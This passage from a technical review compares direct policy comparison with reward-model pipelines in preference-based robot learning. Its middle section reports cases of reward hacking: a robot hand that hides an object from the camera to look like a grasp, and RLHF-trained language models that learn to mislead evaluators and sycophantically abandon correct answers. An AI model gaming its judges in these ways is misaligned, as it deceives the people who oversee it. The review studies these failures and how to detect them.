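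After 20 trials, each wearer tried the gaits with the highest, middle and lowest estimated scores in random order, without being told which was which. All three wearers ranked the gaits as the algorithm had predicted, which had a 1 in 216 chance of happening by luck. This shows that their answers contained information, but telling the best gait from the worst is an easy test.

In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) adjusted six gait features at once, including step width and pelvis tilt. Six people who had never worn an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour. The researchers then compared the predicted best gait with four random gaits, without telling the wearers that the final test had begun.

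Four wearers preferred the predicted gait all four times, one did so three times and one only once. Together they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, far more than guessing would give. For the wearer who chose it only once, four answers are too few to tell whether the model was wrong, the wearer answered by mistake or their taste had changed. Because the predicted gait was compared with random ones, the results also don't show that it was close to the best possible gait.

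The wearers' disagreements were systematic. Tucker and colleagues fitted a formula to five wearers' preferences and used it to predict the sixth's, leaving out a different wearer each time. The predictions were right at least 62.5% of the time for five of the wearers but only 12.5% of the time for the other, who preferred gaits that kept their weight over their feet. A measure of this kind of stability predicted all of that person's preferences. Averaging the six wearers' answers would have given this person an uncomfortable gait, however many answers the researchers collected.

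*ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) chooses questions that an exoskeleton wearer can answer reliably. Suppose the algorithm gives two gaits equal chances of winning. If this is because they feel almost the same, the wearer's answer will be a coin toss and provide no information. If it is because two equally plausible models each predict a different winner with 95% confidence, the answer will provide about 0.7 bits. The algorithm calculates its uncertainty about the answer, subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the wearer's scores for the gaits were known, and picks the gait with the greatest difference.

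Wearers also placed each gait in a category such as "bad" or "neutral". Li and colleagues expected these labels to be noisier than comparisons, because a wearer has to remember every earlier gait to use the categories consistently. But the labels helped the algorithm avoid gaits in the lowest category. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes these as gaits that feel so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat them.

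Researchers still use this approach. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) also uses each wearer's own answers, which avoids having to collect data from many people first.

### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question is the simplest way to measure how reliable a judge is. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* (El Husaini, Maberry and Martin, 2023), 14 people walked in ankle exoskeletons with about ten settings. Each person tried the settings twice in the same order. After three minutes with each setting, they marked their comfort on a line that also showed their previous mark, so each answer was higher than, lower than or the same as the one before.

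Only 48% of 125 repeated comparisons gave the same result both times, while chance alone would give about 33%. In 65 cases the wearer reported a change in comfort both times, and in 39 of these (60%) the change was in the same direction.

If errors are independent and equally common for every pair, the share of matching answers, a, gives the cost of slips directly:

increase in duels = 1 / (2a − 1)

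Agreement of 82% corresponds to a slip rate of 10%, and 68% corresponds to 20%. At 60% agreement, the slip rate is about 28%, and the search needs five times as many duels.

But slips may not explain all of this inconsistency. For six of the 14 people, the most comfortable settings were more moderate the second time, perhaps because the wearers had got used to the device. Some people said they had noticed a difference at first but could no longer feel it after three minutes. El Husaini and colleagues also point out that comfort is only one part of preference. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* cites an earlier experiment in which wearers adjusted an ankle exoskeleton themselves and reliably found their preferred setting without seeing the values.

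### Judges who don't know which policy they are watching

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons to rank seven existing policies for a robot arm. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own tasks and scenes. For each comparison, a server picked two policies at random and hid their identities by giving the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator ran one policy after the other from closely matched starting conditions, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better.

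The evaluators made 612 comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, they also scored the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 runs in all. The average progress in these runs gave a reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking from comparisons was closer to it than the ranking from a conventional test with 44 runs per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. However, the reference ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage over the conventional test, and any bias the evaluators shared would affect both the comparisons and the reference ranking.

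Letting evaluators choose the tasks creates many near-ties. If both policies succeed 10% of the time, exactly one succeeds in only 18% of comparisons, compared with 50% if both succeed half the time. Atreya and colleagues therefore estimated the difficulty of groups of tasks together with the skill of the policies. Their formula counts a win for one policy when it would succeed and the other would fail. It counts no winner when both would succeed or both would fail, although the evaluators always had to pick one. The method still ranked the policies more accurately than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

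Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. These preferences may reflect useful information that the score misses, or a shared bias toward movements that look good.

Atreya and colleagues didn't test what happens if some evaluators give random or deliberately misleading answers. *RoboColosseum* (2026) notes that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and makes it hard to change one condition at a time. RoboColosseum also compares physical robots in pairs, but can give more of its trials to pairs whose ranking is still uncertain.

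### One wrong duel or one wrong model

A search that keeps only the winner of each duel is very sensitive to the judge's slips. Suppose the current policy faces 20 worse challengers in turn, and the judge picks the wrong policy 10% of the time. The current policy then wins all 20 duels only 12% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers per duel raises this to 57%, and the majority of five to 84%. Racing reduces the risk by repeating the comparison until the confidence interval for the win rate excludes one half. In a gradient method, a wrong vote usually causes only one small step in the wrong direction.

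A fitted score is less sensitive to judges' occasional mistakes because, like the reward model in Swamy and colleagues' tests, it can average them out over many answers. But it can also spread a systematic error. If judges never notice the robot scraping the wall, the score may reward scraping even in parts of the maze they have never seen. In direct duels, the judges would still miss the scraping, but this would only affect choices between runs they have watched.

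Most tests of robustness use simulated judges. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes B-Pref, a benchmark that replaces people with programs that are irrational in controlled ways. For example, one program reverses a fixed share of its answers, and another gives too much weight to the end of a clip. The second is closer to a shared bias because it errs in the same direction every time.

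If a method requires a policy to agree with every comparison a person makes, one mistaken comparison can exclude the right policy. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) avoid this by accepting any policy that agrees with a sufficient share of the comparisons. If one of three comparisons is wrong, for example, a policy needs to agree with only two. To train a neural network, they use a smooth version of this rule.

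Their method fine-tunes robot policies without a separate reward model. In one test, an arm had to pass some obstacles, and the answers favoured passing on the left. The original policy did so in about 20% of trials. Vatsa and colleagues then reversed some of the answers and compared their method with three others that also train directly on comparisons. The share of trials in which the arm passed on the left was:

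| Method | No answers reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoDiF | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| CPO | 69% | 70% | 71% |
| IPO | 63% | 47% | 58% |
| SimPO | 43% | 9% | 21% |

Reversed answers had little effect on RoDiF here, but they had little effect on CPO either. Other tasks were harder. When the arm had to stack blocks in a particular order, RoDiF followed that order in 52% of trials with correct answers and in 41% with 30% of the answers reversed.

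These figures probably overstate how well the method would handle real judges. Vatsa and colleagues generated the answers by pairing every preferred run with every rejected one, then reversed some at random. A preferred run therefore still won most of its comparisons, whereas a person who misunderstood a run might get all of its comparisons wrong. In the obstacle test, they also set the method's tolerance according to the share of answers they had reversed. Nobody would know that share in practice, although asking the same questions again could provide an estimate.

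The rule also treats a false answer the same as a rare but important one. Vatsa and colleagues set the tolerance at 45% on three of the five tasks. If only 5% of comparisons involve a collision, a policy could contradict the judge on all of them and still be acceptable.

### Setting up the comparisons

Runs should be long enough to show the difference that matters, but no longer. A short clip of a maze robot might leave out whether it reached the target. El Husaini and colleagues suspect that their three-minute trials gave people time to stop noticing differences. Tucker and colleagues let wearers decide when to end each trial. They also found that wearers had difficulty remembering more than two trials, so it helps to show only two runs at a time.

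Both runs should start from the same conditions, which is harder with a physical robot than in a simulator. Akrour and colleagues found that a robot's runs are hard to reproduce even from a fixed starting point. A judge who wants to see a run again should watch a recording, because a repeat may turn out differently.

The judge shouldn't know which policy is the new one, and each policy should go first about half the time. If judges tend to favour the run they saw last, balancing the order keeps that tendency from favouring either policy. An exoskeleton wearer who compares each gait with the previous one always tries the new gait second, so randomising the order can't remove this bias unless the wearer tries the old gait again.

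Judges should be able to say that they have no preference. If they must always pick a winner and do so at random when they have no preference, the expected result is the same as giving each policy half a point, but the estimate is noisier. In the earlier example with 92% ties, forcing a choice requires about 13 times as many duels for the same precision.

A tie can also be informative. Tucker and colleagues discarded "no preference" answers in their 2020 experiment, but *On-board Robot Interactive Training* treats a tie as two contradictory answers, one in favour of each run. Under its error model, this favours weights that give both runs similar scores. That is reasonable when both runs are equally bad, but less so when each is better in a different way and the judge can't weigh one advantage against the other.

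Some questions should be repeated throughout the session without the judge knowing which. If the answers often differ even when the repeats are a few minutes apart, the judge is making mistakes or the runs are too similar to tell apart. If answers agree over a few minutes but not over an hour, the judge's standards have probably drifted, and older answers should count for less. If agreement gets worse towards the end, the judge is probably tired and the session should stop.

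With several judges, some questions should go to all of them. If the judges want the same thing, make mistakes independently and each repeat their own answers 82% of the time, any two of them should also agree 82% of the time. If they agree only 60% of the time, they probably want different things. A group can then decide whose preferences should count, or each person can have their own policy, as with the exoskeletons. High agreement doesn't rule out shared bias, because judges who make the same mistake every time will agree with each other and with themselves. To find that kind of error, someone has to check the judges' answers against something else, such as a sensor that records when the robot touches a wall.

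## Checking whether the behaviour is good or only looks good

If every judge misses the robot scraping the wall, a search that follows their answers will keep the policy that scrapes. This is reward hacking in which the measure being optimised is the judges' approval. One argument for comparing policies directly is that it makes reward hacking less likely than using a reward model does.

### The case for direct comparison

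The basic direct search loop keeps a policy only if a person sees its runs and prefers them, so there is no reward model whose mistakes a policy could exploit. Methods like APRIL are an exception because they use a learned score to pick candidates.

The argument also relies on direct search using few judgments, because a search with few choices has few chances to pick a policy for the wrong reason. That risk depends on how much selection is based on the measure, whether a person or a program applies it. Reward-model pipelines can also use few human judgments. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which a person gave in less than an hour, while the reward model scored all of the policy's about 70 hours of simulated experience.

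Direct search selects only weakly in one round. Picking one policy out of 64 takes 6 bits of information, because 2⁶ = 64. But ten such rounds can supply up to 60 bits, enough to pick one policy out of about 10¹⁸.

### When more optimisation makes things worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Human answers were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, optimised language models against the smaller models, and used the large one to measure true quality.

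They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases true quality first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. The curves fitted these formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × ln d)

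Here d is the distance between the optimised policy and the original one. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors offset that gain. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

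| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is then about as good as choosing from four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

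Two kinds of error produce these curves. The first is random noise. If a score equals true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, then selecting for a high score selects equally for quality and for luck, so only half of any gain in score is real. This slows progress but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the second kind, which arises on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

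Fresh judgments can reduce the second problem. If people supply new comparisons and the reward model is retrained k times, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final true score rises by β × d × ln k, which puts the peak k times as far from the original policy. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. The gain doesn't affect the loss from noise.

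When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley over and over. A direct search uses new human judgments for every selection, so it should be least prone to this kind of error.

That supports direct comparison only where the judge is right. Gao and colleagues defined the large model's output as the truth in their experiments. They point out that people may choose an option that only appears to match what they want, and that their experiments don't cover this.

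### Removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested direct preference optimisation and two other methods, none of which uses a separate reward model. They trained language models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As they let the policies move further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell, much as it does with a separate reward model. The policies allowed to move furthest often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse.

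Rafailov and colleagues explain this with a question that has three possible answers. The data contain two comparisons of the first answer with the second, and each answer won once. The training rule depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that people compared. A policy that gives each of these two answers half the time satisfies it. So does a policy that gives these two equally rarely and almost always gives the third, which nobody has judged and which may be terrible.

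This failure can only happen when the set of comparisons is fixed. In a search that collects fresh judgments, a policy that kept giving the third answer would lose its next comparison if that answer were terrible. So the result doesn't show that direct policy search over-optimises in the same way.

Biases in the judgments carry over to the policy. If people tend to prefer long answers, direct preference optimisation exaggerates that tendency, and the policy's answers get longer and longer. Rafailov and colleagues tried a correction for length, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation. Asking the same people again wouldn't help either, because they would still prefer the longer answer.

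### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's 2017 post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object in the clips that people compared.

This happened in a pipeline with a reward model, but the error came from the judges. They approved of this behaviour, and the reward model had learned to predict their approval. A judge who prefers a clip of a hand hiding the object to a clip of a hand missing it would also promote the hiding policy in a direct duel. The direct search might even reach that policy in small steps, since each policy that covers a little more of the object looks a little more like a grasp.

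OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

### Wrong answers that people believe

The robot is a single case that someone noticed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often people miss the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward-model pipeline applied to language models. They trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether the work came from a model before or after the training.

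| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so most of the extra approval was unearned. The programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra approval wasn't due to laziness. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator thought of.

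These models all trained on stand-ins for human approval, such as a model of past preferences, rather than on live human answers. Their outputs still fooled people who had played no part in the training, which suggests that the training did more than exploit quirks of the stand-ins. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Rewarding approval is therefore the likely cause of the misleading outputs, and a direct search relies on approval too.

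Evaluators might judge better when they compare two answers than when they assess one alone, because seeing a correct answer can help them notice that the other is wrong. Wen and colleagues showed each evaluator one output at a time, so their results don't show whether this is true. Comparison can't help when both answers are wrong, which is common early in a search.

More recent results also show that approval and accuracy can diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements).

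*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one language model with different personas, each set by written instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the persona told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a persona told to agree with the user. The researchers then had about 400 people discuss policy questions or improve emails with one of the personas. The accuracy-first persona got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction.

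This doesn't mean people prefer wrong answers. The questions they discussed were matters of opinion, and the emails turned out about equally well with every persona, so people may simply have liked a pleasanter assistant that was just as useful. But they didn't rate the uninstructed model and the most agreeable persona significantly differently, even though one of them gave in to pressure far more often. That should worry anyone who selects policies by approval, although people had little chance to notice the difference here.

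Human preferences are not always the main cause of sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how preference data can bias a reward and so change a model's behaviour. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented language models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was there before the preference stage began. That stage increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one of the others, the model abandoned correct answers 48.0% of the time after the preference stage, down from 53.4% before it.

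The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and other language models did much of the scoring. The finding still matters for policy search because selection can preserve a flaw that is already common among the candidates, or make it more common.

### A knockout with 64 policies

Suppose 64 grasping policies enter a knockout tournament, with one duel per match. Each policy has a 1% chance of being a fake, meaning that it only looks good, and a fake wins 90% of its duels against honest policies. The chance that the tournament includes at least one fake is

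1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

A lone fake has to win six rounds, and its chance of doing so is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

Tournaments with several fakes are riskier. To include them, let f be the chance that a policy entering a round is a fake. A match produces a fake winner if both policies are fakes, or if one is and it wins, so the chance for the next round is

f² + 2 × 0.9 × f(1 − f)

Repeating this for each round gives:

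| Candidates | Duels | Chance that the winner is a fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 8 | 7 | 5.7% |
| 64 | 63 | 28% |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 94% |

So choosing a champion with 63 human judgments is 28 times as likely to yield a fake as picking at random. Deciding each match by the majority of three independent duels, to guard against mistakes, makes this worse, because a fake then wins 97% of its matches and the chance of a fake champion rises to 42%. If the fakes were less convincing and won only 60% of single duels, the chance after six rounds would be about 3%.

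A reward model could do worse with the same judges. If it learns from many of their answers that fakes usually win, it will score every fake above every honest policy. Picking the highest-scoring of 64 policies then selects a fake whenever the 64 include one, which happens 47% of the time. The knockout gives some protection because the judge occasionally rejects a fake, whereas the reward model averages out those rejections. This is an advantage for direct comparison, but its 28% risk of selecting a fake is still too high to trust a robot.

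### Checking the winner

Suppose a test catches 80% of fakes and never rejects an honest policy. If the search tests only the champion, and starts again with new candidates whenever the champion fails, the chance of ending up with a fake falls from 28% to about 7%. Testing all 64 candidates beforehand and replacing those that fail gives almost the same result, so one careful check at the end of each tournament is a good use of effort. With the reward model, checking the top-scoring policy cuts the risk from 47% to about 15%.

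A second camera can check the grasping robot, because a side view shows when a hand that hides the object from the front isn't holding it. The judges can see this view during the search, or someone can hold it back to test the winning policy. Showing it to the judges is enough in a direct search, but in a pipeline the reward model usually needs the side view too, or another input that shows whether the hand is holding the object.

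Measuring the outcome removes the need to judge from a picture. When the robot raises its hand, a scale under the object shows whether the object was lifted. For the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, a full set of tests, averaging about 34 per problem, served the same purpose. Such a measurement rarely covers everything people want, since a robot can lift a cup and crush it. It works well for rejecting winners that people chose for other reasons. A pipeline can also use it to reject winners, or can include it in the reward, but if it is in the reward, the policy may learn to exploit it.

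New judges can show whether a policy has merely adapted to the tastes of the people who selected it. If the reward model's score has risen but new judges don't prefer the latest policy to an earlier one, training has probably gone too far. But new judges who see the same pictures under the same time limit will often make the same mistakes. The evaluators who approved the wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment were new judges of this kind. It is therefore better to give new judges more time or more information than the old ones had. The correct answers for the reading task, for example, came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

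Longer runs can expose bad behaviour that looks fine in a short clip. Two seconds of a Pong volley don't show that the volley never ends, and a short clip of a robot hand doesn't show whether the object comes along when the hand moves away. Christiano and colleagues found that longer video game clips were often easier to compare because they gave more context. This applies both to people who judge duels and to people who supply training data for a reward model.

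Finally, someone should try to make the winning policy fail, for example by moving the object, changing the lighting or starting the robot from a position that never came up in the search. Just watching a few good runs is a weaker check, because the person inspecting them can be misled in the same way as the judges, a risk Wen and colleagues warn developers about. They also tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people by itself.

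Any check loses value if the search keeps using it. If the search discards each champion that the side camera shows is not holding the object, and breeds new candidates from those that pass, it selects for policies that look good from both angles. Some of these may still not be holding the object. The same happens in a pipeline when developers retrain until a test stops failing. At least one check should therefore be kept out of the search and used only to decide whether to accept the final policy.

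## Counting the cost against a pipeline with a reward model

Suppose the maze robot's designers can collect at most 1,000 human answers. They can use all of them to compare policies directly, or they can fit a reward model to them and train the robot on the model's scores.

### What 1,000 answers buy

If the better policy wins 70% of the time, each choice between two policies takes 47 duels, so 1,000 duels are enough for about 21 choices. If one in five random changes to the robot's weights is an improvement, the search finds about four improvements in those 1,000 duels.

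The search can get more from the same budget by tolerating mistakes. Suppose every change either wins or loses 70% of its duels. The majority of nine duels is then right about a change 90% of the time, and the budget is enough to test 111 changes. The search keeps about 20 improvements and 9 changes for the worse. Three duels per change are too few. The search can then test 333 changes, but it keeps slightly more bad ones than good ones, because most changes are bad and a majority of three is wrong 22% of the time.

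The search rarely uses an answer twice, because comparisons between earlier policies give no information about a new one. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) gives this as the reason ranking policies takes more answers than Wilson's method, which reuses every answer.

A reward model fitted to the same 1,000 answers can score a million runs. The answers contain no extra information, but the model adds the assumption that runs with similar contents are similarly good. If its score has ten weights, there are 100 answers per weight, and the same ten weights are used to score every new run. If the assumption is wrong, the scores of all million runs share the error, and training favours the runs whose scores the error raises most.

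The number of answers also doesn't show how much human time they take. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two short clips, so 1,000 answers would take them 50 to 83 minutes. Just watching both runs in 1,000 duels between 200-second maze runs would take 111 hours. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments with whole runs, but used less than ten times as much human time. They found that longer clips made each answer more useful but gave less information per second of video. Runs are harder to shorten in a direct search, because judges need to see how each one turns out.

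### How many answers reward-model systems have used

In the 2017 experiments, 700 answers per task were enough for eight simulated robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Answers from people were usually 50 to 100% as efficient as answers that a program generated from the true reward. On one task, people's answers were better, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. With 1,400 of the program's answers per task, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave them more guidance along the way.

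Video games took more human answers, 5,500 per game. The agents learned most of the seven games to some extent but never got past the first level of Qbert. They often did about as well with human answers as with 40% fewer simulated ones. For behaviours that had no reward function, the researchers answered the questions themselves. They gave 900 answers for the backflip, 800 to make a robot run on one leg, and about 1,300 to make a car keep level with traffic.

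Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so luck may account for some of the differences. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the cost of computing at about $25, so needing fewer answers would not have saved them much. It would save more if the judge were a doctor, or someone who has to walk in an exoskeleton to answer.

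Later systems needed far fewer answers, but they started with more knowledge of the task. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write reward functions as computer code:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and writes six reward functions.
2. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains one policy on each.
3. A person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst.
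4. The language model reads these choices, along with data from training, and writes six new functions.

Five rounds, plus a final choice among the five winners, take 49 comparisons. On seven harder robot tasks with a simulated judge, the method beat three systems that learned a reward model from 15,000 simulated answers each. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30.

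But most of that advantage came from the language model's knowledge. Yu and colleagues also had the language model write 30 reward functions without any feedback and kept the best. This version also beat the 15,000-answer systems on all seven tasks. For a robot hand turning an object, the scores were 0.3 for the best reward-model system, 9.5 without feedback and 13.2 with 49 simulated answers. The answers therefore account only for the rise from 9.5 to 13.2. When volunteers judged instead, the score was 10.7.

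People's judgments mattered more where success was hard to define. One volunteer guided a simulated humanoid towards jumping like a person. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs but never took off over one that got off the ground by lifting one leg. Later policies bent both legs and lowered the body before jumping. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred the resulting jump to the best one produced without feedback.

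This method combines features of both routes. Each policy trains on a reward for every step, but no program fits that reward to people's answers, and people choose between finished policies. They wait several hours between rounds while the next six policies train.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used 350 human comparisons to train a simulated off-road robot. The judges also ticked reasons for their choice, such as a safer distance from obstacles or a smoother path, and the reward model learned to predict these as well. Adding the learned reward to a hand-written one raised the share of trials in which the robot reached its goal from 67.5% to 77.5%. The hand-written reward already defined the task by rewarding the robot for reaching the goal and penalising collisions, so the 350 comparisons only had to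 refine its behaviour.

| System | Answers | Source of answers | Other guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 per task | People | None for most tasks |
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 1,400 per task | Program | None |
| Christiano and colleagues, video games | 5,500 per game | People | None |
| Reward-model systems tested by Yu and colleagues | 15,000 per task | Program | None |
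| Yu and colleagues | 49 per task | Program, with smaller trials on people | Language model that reads the task and the simulator's code |
| Nayak and colleagues | 350 | People | Hand-written reward |

The low figures of 2025 and 2026 therefore don't show that reward models have become 15 or 100 times better at learning from people. A direct search could use the same help, for example by starting from policies already trained on a language model's reward functions.

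### What the theory promises

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give the clearest theoretical case for learning a reward. They put a program between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm:

1. Run a random policy once and keep the run as a baseline.
2. When the learning algorithm wants a reward for a new run, check every reward function that still fits the judge's answers.
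3. If they nearly agree on how much better the new run is than the baseline, return that difference without asking anyone.
4. If they disagree, have the judge compare the new run with the baseline many times, and convert the share of wins into a difference in reward.
5. Drop the reward functions that no longer fit.

The learning algorithm needs no more runs than it would with a true reward. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward might be, because once the plausible reward functions agree, training can continue without more answers. By contrast, the reward-free backward algorithm of Zhang and colleagues needs a new answer after every two batches of runs for as long as it learns.

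Suppose a robot moves between 10 states for 10 steps, has 4 actions, and can earn up to one point per step. If the judge compares single actions, the bound on questions is of the order of

S²A²H² / (α²ε²)

where S, A and H are the numbers of states, actions and steps, ε is the acceptable shortfall in points, and α is the smallest slope of the link function. With the logistic curve, α is about 0.2 here. For a shortfall of one point, the bound comes to about 4 million questions, leaving out constants and logarithms, while the corresponding bound on training is only 40,000 runs. Halving the shortfall quadruples both.

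The result is more useful when the reward is simpler than the environment. If the judge cares about a weighted sum of three known features, the same calculation gives about 23,000 questions, regardless of the number of states. This advantage disappears when the reward has a separate value for every action in every state. Abdelkareem and colleagues report a bound for the reward-free algorithm of Xu and colleagues that also grows with S² and 1/ε², so in this case the theory gives little reason to expect a reward model to need far fewer questions.

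Wang and colleagues make three demanding assumptions: the true reward is among the functions the program considers, the link function is known, and its slope never gets too close to zero. They prove that the last two can't be dropped in general. If the link function is unknown, even with only two possibilities, or if the judge always picks the better run, then in some problems no number of answers can identify the best policy. The treatment that killed 49% of patients was an example of the second case.

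Comparing whole runs also makes the bound much worse. Two 10-step runs can differ by up to 10 points, where the logistic curve is almost flat, so the factor 1/α² rises from about 26 to about 485 million. The more recent analysis by Ben Yahmed and colleagues suggests that much of this increase comes from the proof method.

If preferences don't follow any reward, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner instead. When only the final states of two runs matter, two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other, and the judge compares their final states after every episode. This takes as many questions as episodes, so the method loses the reduction in human effort that came from assuming a reward exists.

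Asking people to rank several runs at once could also reduce the number of questions. Under a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, ranking K runs can cut the bound by up to a factor of K. Wang and colleagues suspect this may be an artefact of the model, because their proof relies on showing the judge several copies of the same two runs and treating the resulting comparisons as independent. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) studies the trade-off between the number of questions and the regret during learning.

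### Fitting a policy to stored comparisons

Some methods skip the reward model but still use each answer many times. They adjust the policy on a fixed set of comparisons until its probabilities agree with the judge's choices. Because the policy's parameters affect its behaviour in many situations, each answer also influences runs that nobody has judged.

Direct preference optimisation works out an implied score from how far a policy has moved from its starting point:

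implied score = β × ln(new probability / original probability)

The number β controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. Suppose β is 1, and the new policy makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected one half as likely. The implied scores then differ by ln 4, which the logistic curve converts to a predicted 80% chance that the judge picks the preferred answer. Training adjusts the policy to make such predictions match the stored choices.

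The formula comes from the exact solution of a particular reward problem. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* points out that the derivation holds only for single decisions, or when the result of each action is certain. It suits text, because adding a given word to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence, but not a robot whose wheels slip, because the same action can then have different results.

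Joey Hejna and colleagues proposed contrastive preference learning in 2023 for tasks with many steps. They assume that people prefer the run whose actions are closer to the best available ones, even if bad luck spoils its outcome. In the simplest version, the predicted preference depends on the total log-probability the policy gives to each run's actions. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to every action in one ten-step run and 0.4 to every action in another, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is about 90%. The method needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning, but it still relies on a link function.

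An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, measure how far the policy's actions are from those in each clip. Suppose the average distance is 0.2 for the preferred clip and 0.8 for the rejected one. If both distances counted equally, the policy would score well for being closer to the preferred clip, but it would score just as well with distances of 5.2 and 5.8, when it resembles neither. They therefore give the distance from the rejected clip less weight, so that a policy can't do well just by moving away from bad behaviour.

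This method also needs a stand-in for the human judge. An and colleagues train a preference predictor on 100 to 500 human answers per task, then use it to label pairs from a much larger collection of runs. The predictor compares two clips without scoring either one, so it isn't a reward model, but its mistakes still carry over into the labels.

An and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, using the same kind of human answers for all the methods that learned from preferences. Their main rival was a reward model followed by one of two standard algorithms, IQL and CQL, which learn from stored runs. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the average results were:

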